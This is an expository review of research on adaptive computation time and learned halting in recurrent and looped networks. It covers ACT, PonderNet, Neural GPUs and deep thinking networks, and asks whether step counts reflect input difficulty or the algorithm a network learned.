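For each task and time penalty, Graves trained 20 networks from different random starting points. Three of the tasks encoded a sequential problem in single vectors, which the network would need several steps to process.

For parity, he presented each string as a single vector of 64 numbers, so the network could not read it symbol by symbol. A random number of the entries were 1 or −1, the rest were 0, and the network had to report whether the number of ones was odd. Without ACT, the network made one pass through a single layer of 128 units and was wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 percent.

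In the logic task, each vector contained two bits and a list of up to ten logic gates, such as AND and XOR. The network had to apply the first gate to the two bits, apply each later gate to the two most recent bits, and carry the final bit over to the next vector. An LSTM without ACT made a mistake in about 20 percent of sequences. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.01 or less, the error rate was close to zero.

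In the addition task, the network received up to five numbers, each with up to five digits, and had to output the running total after each new number. Networks with ACT solved the task perfectly at every time penalty Graves tried. Unusually, those with higher penalties needed fewer training examples.

The sorting task was less favourable to ACT, because the network received the 2 to 15 numbers one at a time and already had several steps to process them. ACT cut the error from about 12 percent to about 6 percent, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Part of the remaining error may come from the data, since some of the random numbers were almost equal.

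All these tests used inputs of the sizes seen in training. The parity and sorting networks could not take larger ones, because the parity network had exactly 64 inputs and the sorting network could indicate only 15 positions. The experiments show that ACT helps networks learn these tasks, but they did not include tests on longer inputs like those that supported the claim that the Neural Turing Machine had learned a copying procedure.

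### Step counts as a sign of the algorithm

Graves tried to infer which algorithm the networks had learned from how the number of steps grew with the difficulty of the input. On the addition task, most networks took a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of digits, and the most efficient ones took about one extra step per extra digit. He expected this pattern from long addition, which handles one column at a time.

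On the parity task, the number of steps taken by the more successful networks also rose roughly linearly with the number of nonzero elements. Networks with low time penalties differed widely in how long they took, even when they were equally accurate. Graves suggested that a higher penalty leads a network to find the parity of a larger group of elements at each step and then combine the results, but he did not look inside the networks to check.

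The logic results are harder to explain. The networks with the lowest penalties averaged five or six steps, close to the average number of gates, which Graves took as some evidence that they applied one gate per step. But some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, and step counts rose steadily only from five gates upwards. He suspected that the networks used one method for short lists of gates and another for long ones. The matching averages are weak evidence for one gate per step if the step counts for individual inputs don't follow the number of gates.

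In sorting, the number of steps spiked near the end of the input, presumably because the network did most of its comparing there. Efficient sorting methods need on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons for $N$ items, or $\log N$ per item. In the better networks, the number of steps per input grew more slowly than the length of the list, but Graves could not tell whether the growth was logarithmic. Even a clear logarithmic curve would be ambiguous, because his 512-cell LSTM can make many comparisons in a single update.

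### Repeating every input the same number of times

ACT lets a recurrent network make more than one update per input, and it lets the number of updates vary. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks that repeated every input the same number of times. They counted a task as solved at 98 percent accuracy.

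| Task | One update per input | ACT, lowest average that solved the task | Fixed repetition, lowest number that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | not solved | 1.81 updates | 2 updates |
| Addition | not solved | 5.08 updates | 3 updates |

Networks with fixed repetition also learned faster. On parity, a network with two updates per input needed 22,000 training steps, while the best ACT network needed 53,000. On addition, a network with five updates per input needed 514,000 steps, compared with 899,000 for ACT. The additional computation therefore explains the improvement on these tasks, and varying the amount brought no measurable benefit.

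These results also make step counts weaker evidence of which algorithm a network learned. A network that adds five-digit numbers in three steps can't be working through them one digit at a time. The one-step-per-digit pattern in Graves's networks may still reflect what those networks did, but the task did not require it. The results differ even more on parity, where the ACT networks that Fojo and colleagues trained averaged only about two steps, which leaves little room for the count to grow with the number of elements. The same method on the same task can produce very different running times, depending on details of training.

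Two steps are enough for a shortcut that counts the ones and then looks up the parity of that count. In the first step, 64 of the 128 units could each detect whether one element equals 1. In the second, the other 64 could each compare the number of ones with a different total from 1 to 64, and an output with alternating positive and negative weights would then give the parity. Fojo and colleagues did not examine whether their networks used this shortcut.

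Their comparison was limited to parity and addition, with one reported result for each setting. They used a learning rate ten times higher than Graves had, and trained without his 16 parallel workers. Their ACT networks failed on addition at time penalties of 0.1 and 0.001, both within the range where his had succeeded. Fixed repetition also requires someone to choose the number of updates for each task, since two updates solved parity but not addition, and too many made training unstable. ACT found a suitable number by itself on parity, but only when the time penalty was low enough.

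### Pauses in Wikipedia text

To test ACT on real data, Graves trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Wikipedia articles, including their formatting codes. ACT made little difference to the error, and the networks took far fewer steps per input than on the artificial tasks. They took more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. He suggested that they used the extra steps to predict the next word or clause, much as people pause when they read at their own pace.

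Two observations suggest that the networks do not simply take more steps wherever the next character is hard to predict. They took extra steps at full stops, although the next character is nearly always a space and therefore easy to predict. They did not take extra steps for the digits of random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict. Extra steps cannot help predict a random digit and would only increase the time penalty. Graves therefore hoped that step counts could separate structure from noise better than prediction error does.

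The pauses do seem to follow something other than immediate difficulty, but the evidence that the network detects boundaries in general is thin. Graves illustrated the pattern with passages processed by a single network, and its halting unit could simply have learned to respond to particular characters, such as spaces, full stops and the opening brackets of formatting codes. An experimenter could test this by removing the spaces from the text and checking whether the network still pauses between words. It is also unclear what the pauses achieve, since the predictions barely improved. Forcing the network to take one step at each space, then measuring its errors on the following word, would test whether it uses the extra time as Graves proposed.

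### Later comparisons with fixed steps

Researchers have since compared ACT with fixed numbers of steps on other tasks, with mixed results. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tests transformers on rows of 20 binary cells, where a hidden rule produces each row from the one before. The network has to infer the rule from ten rows and predict a row up to four steps ahead. Adding ACT to each layer of a four-layer transformer improved predictions two steps ahead but not three or four. Running every layer three times, about the most that ACT used, worked about as well as ACT when the network had to predict only the final row, but worse when training also required it to predict the rows in between.

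When ACT does better, it may not be because the number of steps varies. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) compares ACT with a fixed 18 steps in a transformer that repeats the same layer. Over three training runs, ACT averaged 56.9 percent accuracy and the fixed version 53.4 percent. The ACT runs fell within about one point of each other, while the fixed runs ranged from 44.9 to 63.4 percent, and the best of them beat every ACT run. The paper suggests that ACT evens out differences between runs by averaging its results over all steps, whereas the fixed version uses only the last step. Averaging the output over a fixed number of steps would test this explanation directly.

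In other experiments, ACT did worse than a fixed number of steps, but other ways of varying the number did better. In *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020) tested ACT in a network that answers questions about images of simple objects, such as how many metal things there are. ACT was no more accurate than a fixed number of steps with the same amount of computation. The time penalty had little effect on the number of steps, which averaged only 3.2 even with no penalty.

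Eyzaguirre and Soto replaced it with a method that runs every step during training, so the loss has a gradient with respect to all of them. Each step produces an answer and an uncertainty, and the product of the uncertainties so far limits how much later steps can change the result. During testing, the network stops once the remaining steps cannot change which answer is ahead. This version was more accurate than using a fixed number of steps with the same average computation, and it took more steps on the kinds of question that require more reasoning. On a second set of questions, about more varied images, the network gained little from more than two steps, and the method saved computation but slightly reduced accuracy.

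Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, found a similar pattern in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which they adapted to repeat three of its middle layers. The model correctly answered 49.96 percent of a set of mathematical word problems with one pass through these layers and 54.71 percent with two. ACT stopped after one pass on every problem, as did PonderNet, a later halting method, so both scored 49.96 percent. When the researchers required at least two passes, ACT never took a third.

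They then trained a halting unit on a record of whether further passes lowered the loss on each training example. This is the information that ACT's gradient lacks once a network has settled on one step. With a minimum of two passes, the new unit reached 56.92 percent at an average of 2.04, so it gained over two percentage points by adding passes on only a small share of the problems. It still needed the minimum, because without it the unit mostly stopped after one pass. (The name ACT now also covers other methods, such as the halting rule in the puzzle solvers discussed in *Less is More* (2025), which applies only during training.)

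*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) describes a small image classifier that also benefited from varying the time. The classifier makes a prediction at each of five time steps and averages them with learned weights. Choosing the weights separately for each image gave higher accuracy than using the same weights for all images, at equal average time. The classifier relied more on later steps when part of an image was covered, although it was never trained on covered images. Its time per image also correlated with how long people took to classify the same images (0.299, or 0.258 after controlling for image difficulty). This "time" measures how much the answer relies on later steps, so it doesn't show that the classifier would save computation by stopping early.

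## Later halting methods, and whether stopping time tracks difficulty

ACT scores the average of a network's outputs, and its gradient carries no information about steps the network did not take. Later methods fix both problems, and researchers have compared the resulting stopping times with several measures of difficulty, such as the number of facts behind an answer or the length of a route through a maze. Harder inputs usually get more steps on average. But a network can take more steps on hard inputs and still get them wrong, and training it to choose when to stop can make its answers worse.

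### A probability of stopping at each step

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat the stopping time as random. After step $n$, the network outputs a prediction $\hat{y}_n$ and a number $\lambda_n$, the probability that it stops now if it has not stopped before. The probability of stopping at exactly step $n$ is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

During training the network runs up to a maximum number of steps, and the last step can take whatever probability is left. Here is an example with a maximum of three steps and made-up losses:

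| Step | $\lambda_n$ | Probability of stopping here | Loss of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (last step) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The expected stopping time is 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.2 steps, and the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.40. Training minimises the expected loss plus a penalty:

$$L = \sum_n p_n\,\mathcal{L}(y,\hat{y}_n) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G)$$

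PonderNet averages losses rather than outputs, so each step's prediction has to be right by itself. If the target is 0.5 and two equally likely steps output 0 and 1, ACT's averaged output matches the target exactly, but PonderNet's loss penalizes both outputs. Averaging losses also gives the halting values a more useful gradient. If stopping after the first step has a loss of 1.0 and continuing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, training lowers $\lambda_1$.

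The penalty compares the stopping probabilities with a geometric prior $p_G$, which stops with the same probability $\lambda_p$ at every step and so averages $1/\lambda_p$ steps. The KL divergence, $\sum_n p_n \ln(p_n/p_G(n))$, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. With $\lambda_p = 0.5$, the prior in the example is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the divergence is 0.19. The penalty discourages the network from running much longer than the prior and from ruling out any stopping time. After each step $n$, the trained network stops with probability $\lambda_n$ and returns that step's prediction.

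On the parity task that Graves designed, PonderNet failed only when the prior averaged about one step. When the prior averaged ten steps, PonderNet learned to use about three. To test extrapolation, Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet and ACT on vectors of 96 numbers with 1 to 48 nonzero entries, then tested them on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right, while ACT did no better than chance.

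A table of counts cannot easily explain this success. If 1 and −1 were equally likely, a training vector seldom contained more than 34 ones, whereas the average test vector contained about 36, so the table would have had almost no training on the counts found in about half of the test vectors. PonderNet took about five steps on these vectors, too few to go through the entries one at a time. Banino and colleagues take the increase from three steps on the original task as a sign that the network adapts to difficulty. But the three-step figure comes from networks trained on vectors of 64 numbers, so differences in training may explain part of the increase.

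### Step counts for sentences and image regions

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with one layer applied repeatedly. ACT runs separately at each position. When a position halts, the network copies its state forward unchanged so positions still running can attend to it.

Dehghani and colleagues tested this design on the bAbI questions, treating each sentence of a story as one position. The model took an average of 2.3 steps for questions that depend on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. In the three-fact stories, it stopped processing many sentences after one or two steps and continued with only a few. They concluded that the model adjusts its steps to the number of facts it needs and learns to ignore irrelevant sentences.

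The averages rise in the expected order, but the standard deviation for three facts was 2.2, larger than the difference between the averages for one fact and three. The three-fact stories were also much longer, so the network may have responded to length or to the type of question. Adding irrelevant sentences to one-fact stories would help separate these explanations. The number of steps also depends on the halting method. Banino and colleagues report that the same kind of transformer needed 10,161 steps to solve all 20 types of question with ACT, but 1,658 with PonderNet, which also made fewer errors.

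Extra steps may not improve accuracy. Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, used ACT in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model averaged five steps, but its accuracy was about the same when the number of steps was fixed anywhere from four to twenty. In one of the errors they examined, the model would have been right if it had stopped after one step.

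*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) applied ACT to images, letting each location stop separately. The network has four blocks of layers, and a location that stops skips the rest of its block. At detecting objects in photographs, this network almost matched the full one (an average precision of 29.0 percent against 29.2) with 72 percent of the computation. Maps of the computation showed that the network used more on objects than on the background.

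Figurnov and colleagues also compared these computation maps with where 24 people had looked in a set of images. The score measures how well a map separates the places people looked at from the rest, and guessing scores 50 percent. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a blurred spot at the centre scored 83.4 percent. Combining the spot with the computation maps raised the score to at most 84.7 percent, while a network built to predict gaze scored 87 percent. The maps therefore added at most 1.3 points to a baseline that ignores the image, though Figurnov and colleagues call the agreement surprisingly good. Gaze is also an indirect measure of difficulty, since people look at what interests them.

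### Harder problems than in training

A better test varies the difficulty directly. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) added ACT to recurrent image networks and trained them on two tasks, judging whether two dots lie on the same curve and marking the route through a maze. Training used curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments, and mazes on grids of 9 × 9 and 15 × 15.

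Their best network usually took four to six steps on the shortest curves and nine on curves of 21 and 24 segments, which were not in its training data. It was right on 92.9 percent of the 21-segment curves and 85.8 percent of the 24-segment curves, where guessing scores 50 percent. In larger mazes the number of steps rose strongly with the length of the route, as expected, because each step of such a network can carry information only a limited distance across the image. Despite the extra steps, accuracy fell to 86.8 percent on 19 × 19 mazes and 50.0 percent on 25 × 25 mazes.

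Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a rule that stops the network once its hidden state has nearly stopped changing, with no learned halting unit. The network did no better than guessing on the longer curves. But they applied this rule to a different recurrent network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning when to stop.

### Separating the gate from the network it trains

Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times, often have a learned gate that works like PonderNet's halting unit. PonderNet's loss weights the error of each step's prediction by the probability of stopping at that step. If a gate trained this way assigns the second pass only 5 percent of the probability on hard inputs, that pass gets little training on them. A poor result could therefore come from stopping at the wrong time or from poorly learned intermediate predictions.

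To tell these causes apart, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained looped transformers with up to six passes to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with at most ten operations. They trained some networks jointly with a gate, which was either linear or a small two-layer network. The other networks had no gate, and each pass had a fixed weight in the loss. These weights were either equal or geometric, with 30, 21, 15, 10, 7 and 17 percent for the six passes.

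The networks without a gate needed another way to stop. One simple rule is to stop when the leading answer's score exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. The table gives the average number of passes each method needed to reach a given accuracy, over three training runs.

| Training | Exit rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
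| Linear gate, equal prior | gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Two-layer gate, equal prior | gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed geometric weights | margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate, geometric prior | gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer gate, geometric prior | gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

The gates had learned to distinguish easy from hard expressions, and gave expressions with more operations a higher probability of a late exit. To see why the networks trained with gates still did badly, Popescu and colleagues forced all inputs to stop after the same pass, and repeated this for each pass. These networks were often less accurate in the early passes, especially on hard expressions. In one pair of models, the network with fixed weights got every answer right after six passes, while the one trained with a gate got 76.1 percent right.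 A network's stopping times can therefore increase with difficulty even when it solves the task poorly.

They confirmed the cause by freezing trained networks and fitting new gates to them, which could change the stopping times but not the predictions. The new gates worked well on networks trained with fixed weights, but on networks trained jointly with a gate they did no better than the original gates. The main fault was therefore in the predictions that joint training had produced, which a more flexible gate could not repair.

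The networks without gates also held information about difficulty. Their uncertainty about the answer at each pass rose almost perfectly with the number of operations (rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00). The distance the hidden state moved between passes tracked difficulty much less reliably, with an average correlation of 0.35 under equal weights. This may help explain why the stopping rule based on the hidden state failed in the vision study.

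A smaller experiment on parity shows that the number of passes is limited evidence of which algorithm a network uses. A network with fixed weights reached 99.6 percent accuracy on strings of up to 40 bits with an average of 1.3 passes. It stayed uncertain for more passes on longer strings, but it did not use one pass per bit.

### Choosing stopping times during training

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, also found that the stopping rule affects what a network learns. They trained looped transformers on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. One group of networks made one pass per input symbol, and a second varied that number at random by up to five. In a third group, a halting unit drew a stopping time at random, and the network trained only on its prediction at that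 time. The halting unit received a higher reward when the loss was lower.

On binary addition, with each method using its own stopping rule, the three groups got 14.3, 29.6 and 39.2 percent of the longer sums right. The learned method also gave the most consistent results across training runs. Randomly varying the number of passes stabilized these networks, much as adding random planning steps had done for the Differentiable Neural Computer. A version with PonderNet's loss did worse than the learned method, and its results varied far more between runs.

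The learned stopping times were later for longer sums, as a procedure that works through the digits would require. But accuracy was only 45.0 percent even when Kuo and colleagues picked the best number of passes for each sum in hindsight, so stopping at the wrong time explains little of the failure. On copying, the learned method was again consistent but got only 41.3 percent of the longer strings right, fewer than either of the other two methods.

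### Exit rules in a released language model

Popescu and colleagues also compared exit rules on Ouro, a looped language model that makes up to four passes. They tested versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on six sets of questions, for twelve comparisons in all. The best simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's own gate in five and used fewer passes in seven, but it did both in only three. Many of the differences were small, and the simple rules had an advantage because the researchers could choose among several. The gate is roughly as good as these rules, so its training has not clearly produced a better stopping rule.

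The ranking also depends on how researchers set the thresholds. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) compared Ouro's gate with a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer would still change. Both methods could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on the data used to set the thresholds. The classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the computation than the gate under a strict version of this limit, which allowed for sampling error, but 2.2 points less under a looser version. The classifier showed no clear advantage over measuring how much the model's answer probabilities had changed since the last pass.

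### What a step count measures

A reported step count may differ from the number of steps the network ran. In the three-step example, the expected stopping time is 2.2, but a rule that stops when the accumulated probability reaches 90 percent always runs all three steps. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found the same gap in language models they had trained on a weighted mixture of the states from all passes. One model's halting unit predicted an average of 3.7 passes out of eight, but the model ran 7.8 under the 90 percent rule. A second model, trained with PonderNet's loss and a strong prior, ran an average of 2.8 passes, though with a threshold of 30 percent instead of 90. When this model processed 32 sequences together, the whole batch had to keep running until its slowest word stopped, which raised the average to 4.4 passes.

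Even when counted correctly, the number of steps a network takes before stopping depends on the network and the stopping rule as much as on the input. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) applied the same stopping rule to two puzzle-solving networks on 42,023 Sudoku boards. The rank correlation between stopping time and the number of blank cells was 0.36 for one network and 0.20 for the other. Harder boards can still take longer on average, but the stopping time on a single board is a poor guide to its difficulty.

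It is therefore safest to read a step count as the time a given network takes to satisfy a given stopping rule. If the count rises with difficulty, the network has some information about difficulty, but this doesn't show that it has a general procedure. The count is better evidence about the procedure when the design limits what one step can do, as in the curve-tracing networks. In other networks, researchers can force an earlier stop and check whether the answer changes. Olszowiec and colleagues, whose results Pagadala reports, found that Ouro's gate stops the computation several passes after the answer has settled, so those last passes were not needed to reach the answer.

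## The Neural GPU and deep thinking networks: running longer on larger problems

The Neural GPU and the deep thinking networks both repeat one convolutional step. Neither has a halting unit. The length of the input fixes the number of steps in a Neural GPU, while the experimenter chooses it in a deep thinking network. A convolution computes the new value at each position from the old values there and at neighbouring positions, using the same weights everywhere, so it works on inputs of any size. If the network learns a correct local rule, it can solve a larger problem just by repeating the step more times. Both designs solved problems many times larger than those in training, but unusual inputs later exposed gaps in what they had learned.

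### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, named their design after graphics processors, which do many small calculations in parallel. For an input of $n$ symbols, the network's state $s$ is a grid of $n$ by 4 cells with 24 numbers in each. The symbols start in the first column, and the other cells start at zero. Each layer then updates the whole grid:

$$s' = u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh(U * (r \odot s) + B)$$

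Here $*$ is a convolution with a window of three by three cells, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $U$ and $B$ are learned in training. The layer computes the gates $u$ and $r$ from $s$ by further convolutions, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. Where $u$ is 1, a cell keeps its contents. The network applies two such layers $n$ times and then reads the answer from the first column.

Because the grid and the number of repeats both grow with $n$, the total work grows with $n^2$. That is enough for multiplication by the school method, which the tape network of Delétang and colleagues had too few steps to carry out. Kaiser and Sutskever note that cellular automata, grids of simple cells that follow a local rule, can multiply two $n$-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to $n$.

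Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. It made no errors in their tests of addition and multiplication, which went up to 2,000 bits. Joulin and Mikolov's stack network got 88 percent of 100-bit sums right and no 200-bit sums, and an LSTM with attention got no 100-bit sums right.

These results came from the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds. Usually only a few reached 2,000 bits without error, though many more worked at 200 bits. To learn multiplication, the network also had to start training with several sets of weights, use them in turn, and gradually merge them into one.

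### Why long carries broke it

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found that Neural GPUs usually fail when a sum requires a long carry. One example is 01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000. In the rightmost column, 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. Each of the next six columns adds 1, 0 and the carried 1, which again gives 0 and carries 1. The last carry makes the leftmost digit 1. If the second number ended in 0, the leftmost digit of the answer would be 0, so that digit depends on a column seven places away.

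Sums of random numbers seldom have such long dependencies. A column with two ones always produces a carry, and a column with two zeros never does. Only a column with a 1 and a 0 passes on a carry it receives. Half of all columns are of this kind, so the chance of a carry passing through $k$ further columns is $2^{-k}$, or about one in a million for 20 columns. A quarter of the columns start a carry, so only about one in 2,100 random 2,000-bit sums contains a carry that passes through 20 or more columns. A network that computed each carry from only the previous 20 columns would therefore get about 99.95 percent of these sums right.

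Price and colleagues' networks got more than 99 percent of long random sums right, but typically failed when a carry went beyond about 20 steps. In decimal addition, a column passes a carry on only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, and most networks became unreliable when a carry went beyond six digits. After training on 20-digit numbers that included long carries, the networks usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30.

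Some training runs did much better. Of 1,121 decimal addition networks that differed only in their random seed, 94 percent reached an error rate of 50 percent when carries were 7 to 9 digits long. Another 5.5 percent didn't reach that error rate until carries were at least 33 digits long, and the best network didn't reach it until 112 digits.

Multiplication had similar gaps. One network made errors on fewer than 1 percent of random pairs of 100-digit numbers and multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but it got 2 times 2 wrong when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. Price and colleagues found that networks trained with different random seeds failed on different zero-padded inputs, so averaging several networks could remove these errors, but all the networks failed on long carries.

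This does not prove that the best networks of 2015 would have failed, because Price and colleagues trained their own, and a few of theirs handled much longer carries than the rest. But random tests could not have settled the question, either for the 2015 networks or for the improved version in Freivalds and Liepins (2017), *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*. The improved version kept errors below 1 percent on inputs 100 times longer than in training, but it could have done so while failing on every long carry.

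Adding 2,000-bit numbers instead of 20-bit ones involves many more columns, but the columns that affect each other are usually about as close together. A test of length generalisation therefore needs inputs on which a plausible shortcut would give the wrong answer, which for addition means numbers that produce long carries. Parity is a stricter test in this respect, because every bit affects the answer even in a random string.

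### Deep thinking networks

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on easy problems and then ran them for more steps on harder ones. Each network has one convolutional layer, a block of four layers that it repeats, and three output layers. With ten iterations of the block, its effective depth is 1 + 40 + 3 = 44 layers. For comparison, they trained feedforward networks of similar depth but with separate weights in every layer.

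In the prefix-sum task, the network must output, at each position, the parity of all the bits up to that point. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits. With 9 to 11 iterations, the recurrent networks got 25 to 35 percent of 40-bit strings completely right, compared with 22 to 25 percent for feedforward networks. More iterations raised the recurrent networks' accuracy above 90 percent. Feedforward networks with as many as 528 layers never exceeded 53 percent.

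For mazes, the network receives an image with a marked start and goal and must mark the route between them. After training on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels, the networks solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes with the 20 iterations used in training, and over 70 percent with five more. For chess puzzles, the network must mark the square a piece should leave and the square it should move to. The networks trained on 600,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below 1,385, and extra iterations modestly improved their results on harder ones.

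Schwarzschild and colleagues also looked at the output after each iteration. On prefix sums, the network became confident about the first bits first and the last bits last, much like a procedure that keeps a running bit, but the design largely forces this order. Each convolution covers three neighbouring positions, so information moves at most four positions per iteration of the block, and no output bit can be reliable until information from the first input bit reaches it. On a chess puzzle, the network at first divided its confidence between a rook move and a queen check, then settled on the rook move. These outputs show the answer becoming more definite, but not how the network compared the moves.

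### Overthinking

In one of the mazes, the output was right for two iterations, and then a few pixels flipped. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this loss of a correct answer overthinking. Schwarzschild and colleagues had partly hidden it by taking the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence.

One likely cause is that the original network receives the problem only at the beginning, so its state has to preserve a description of the problem through every iteration, and small distortions build up. Another likely cause is that training with a fixed number of iterations rewards a correct answer only after the last one, as with the Differentiable Neural Computers that always had ten planning steps.

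Bansal and colleagues changed the network and its training to address both causes. They feed the original input $x$ back in at every iteration, which they call recall. The repeated block $r$ then computes its new state from the previous state and the input together:

$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x])$$

They also added a "progressive loss". In each round of training, the network first runs for a random number of iterations, say 12, without recording gradients. It then continues from that state for another random number, say 9, and the loss measures the error in its answer. The total never exceeds 30. The network cannot rely on a particular iteration count, so it has to learn a step that improves the answer from many different states.

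The table gives average accuracy at the best number of iterations. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings, 9 × 9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. The chess test used the next 100,000 easiest puzzles.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, neither change | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
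| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

The averages leave out networks with less than 99 percent accuracy in training, including about half of the chess networks. Recall accounts for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. On strings, the progressive loss mainly reduced the number of iterations needed to reach peak accuracy, from 466 to 237. On chess puzzles, only the networks with both recall and the progressive loss kept their accuracy over many iterations, while the other recurrent networks became less accurate after about 70.

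With both changes, the networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201 pixels, and got only one pixel wrong in another 20. One network solved an 801 × 801 maze after 20,000 iterations.

Bansal and colleagues also ran networks for 50 iterations on one maze, then replaced their state with the state from a different maze. The networks with both changes still solved the maze in the current input every time, after 29 more iterations on average. They also recovered when the researchers replaced the state with zeros. In the prefix-sum task, when the researchers flipped an input bit after the network had finished, the network corrected its answer, and it took longer the nearer the flipped bit was to the start. A local procedure would behave this way, because a change near the start affects more of the output. These tests show that the network keeps using the input and is not just preserving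 an old answer.

### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) describes this ability to recover more generally. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state or repeating cycle of states wherever it starts. For example, repeating $z \leftarrow (z+1)/2$ approaches 1 from any starting number, so it is path independent. Repeating $z \leftarrow z+1$ is not, because the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps.

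Path independence explains why recall matters. Without recall, the input can influence the network only through the starting state, so a network whose final state didn't depend on its starting state couldn't use the input to solve the problem.

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on an input from its usual starting state, then run it again on the same input from the final state it reached on a different input. The score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting states, averaged over many inputs. Among networks with different depths and training settings, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on a mixture of familiar and harder problems, provided they ran for long enough.

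They also searched for starting states that would make a network fail. A maze network with a score of 0.32 solved 87 percent of 13 × 13 mazes from its usual starting state but none from the states this search found. A network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze from both kinds of starting state.

To test whether path independence causes better generalisation, they retrained 12 prefix-sum networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or randomly varying the number of iterations, raised both the path-independence score and the accuracy on longer strings. Penalising similar final states lowered both. These results are better evidence of causation than the correlation, although varying the number of iterations also stops a network from learning to produce its answer at a fixed iteration, which could improve generalisation independently of path independence.

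In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) build path independence into the network by limiting its weights. Each iteration multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $K$, a number below 1. If $K$ is 0.95, the distance between two starting states shrinks to less than 1 percent of its original size after 90 iterations. They keep $K$ close to 1 because a network that settles too quickly cannot gather information from distant parts of the problem.

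The limit made small networks much more reliable. With 32 channels (numbers per position) instead of the 400 that Bansal and colleagues used, 28 of 30 constrained recall networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy on 512-bit strings, compared with 2 of 30 ordinary ones. Constrained networks are guaranteed to converge, but not to a correct answer. Bear and colleagues trained one to find short round trips through a set of cities. Its trips through 30 cities averaged 6.02 in length, compared with 3.50 for always going to the nearest unvisited city and 15.0 for visiting the cities in random order.

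### The algorithm in the maze solver

The clearest account of an algorithm in these networks comes from work on mazes. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the Alignment Forum, infers from the network's intermediate outputs that it uses a method called dead-end filling. According to *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, each step of this method discards every cell that has only one remaining neighbour, unless the cell is the start or the goal. A side corridor five cells long disappears in five steps, and eventually only the route is left.

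Dead-end filling is a local rule, so it works in a maze of any size. It fails if the maze contains a loop, because every cell on a loop keeps at least two neighbours. The training mazes had no loops, so the rule was enough to solve them all.

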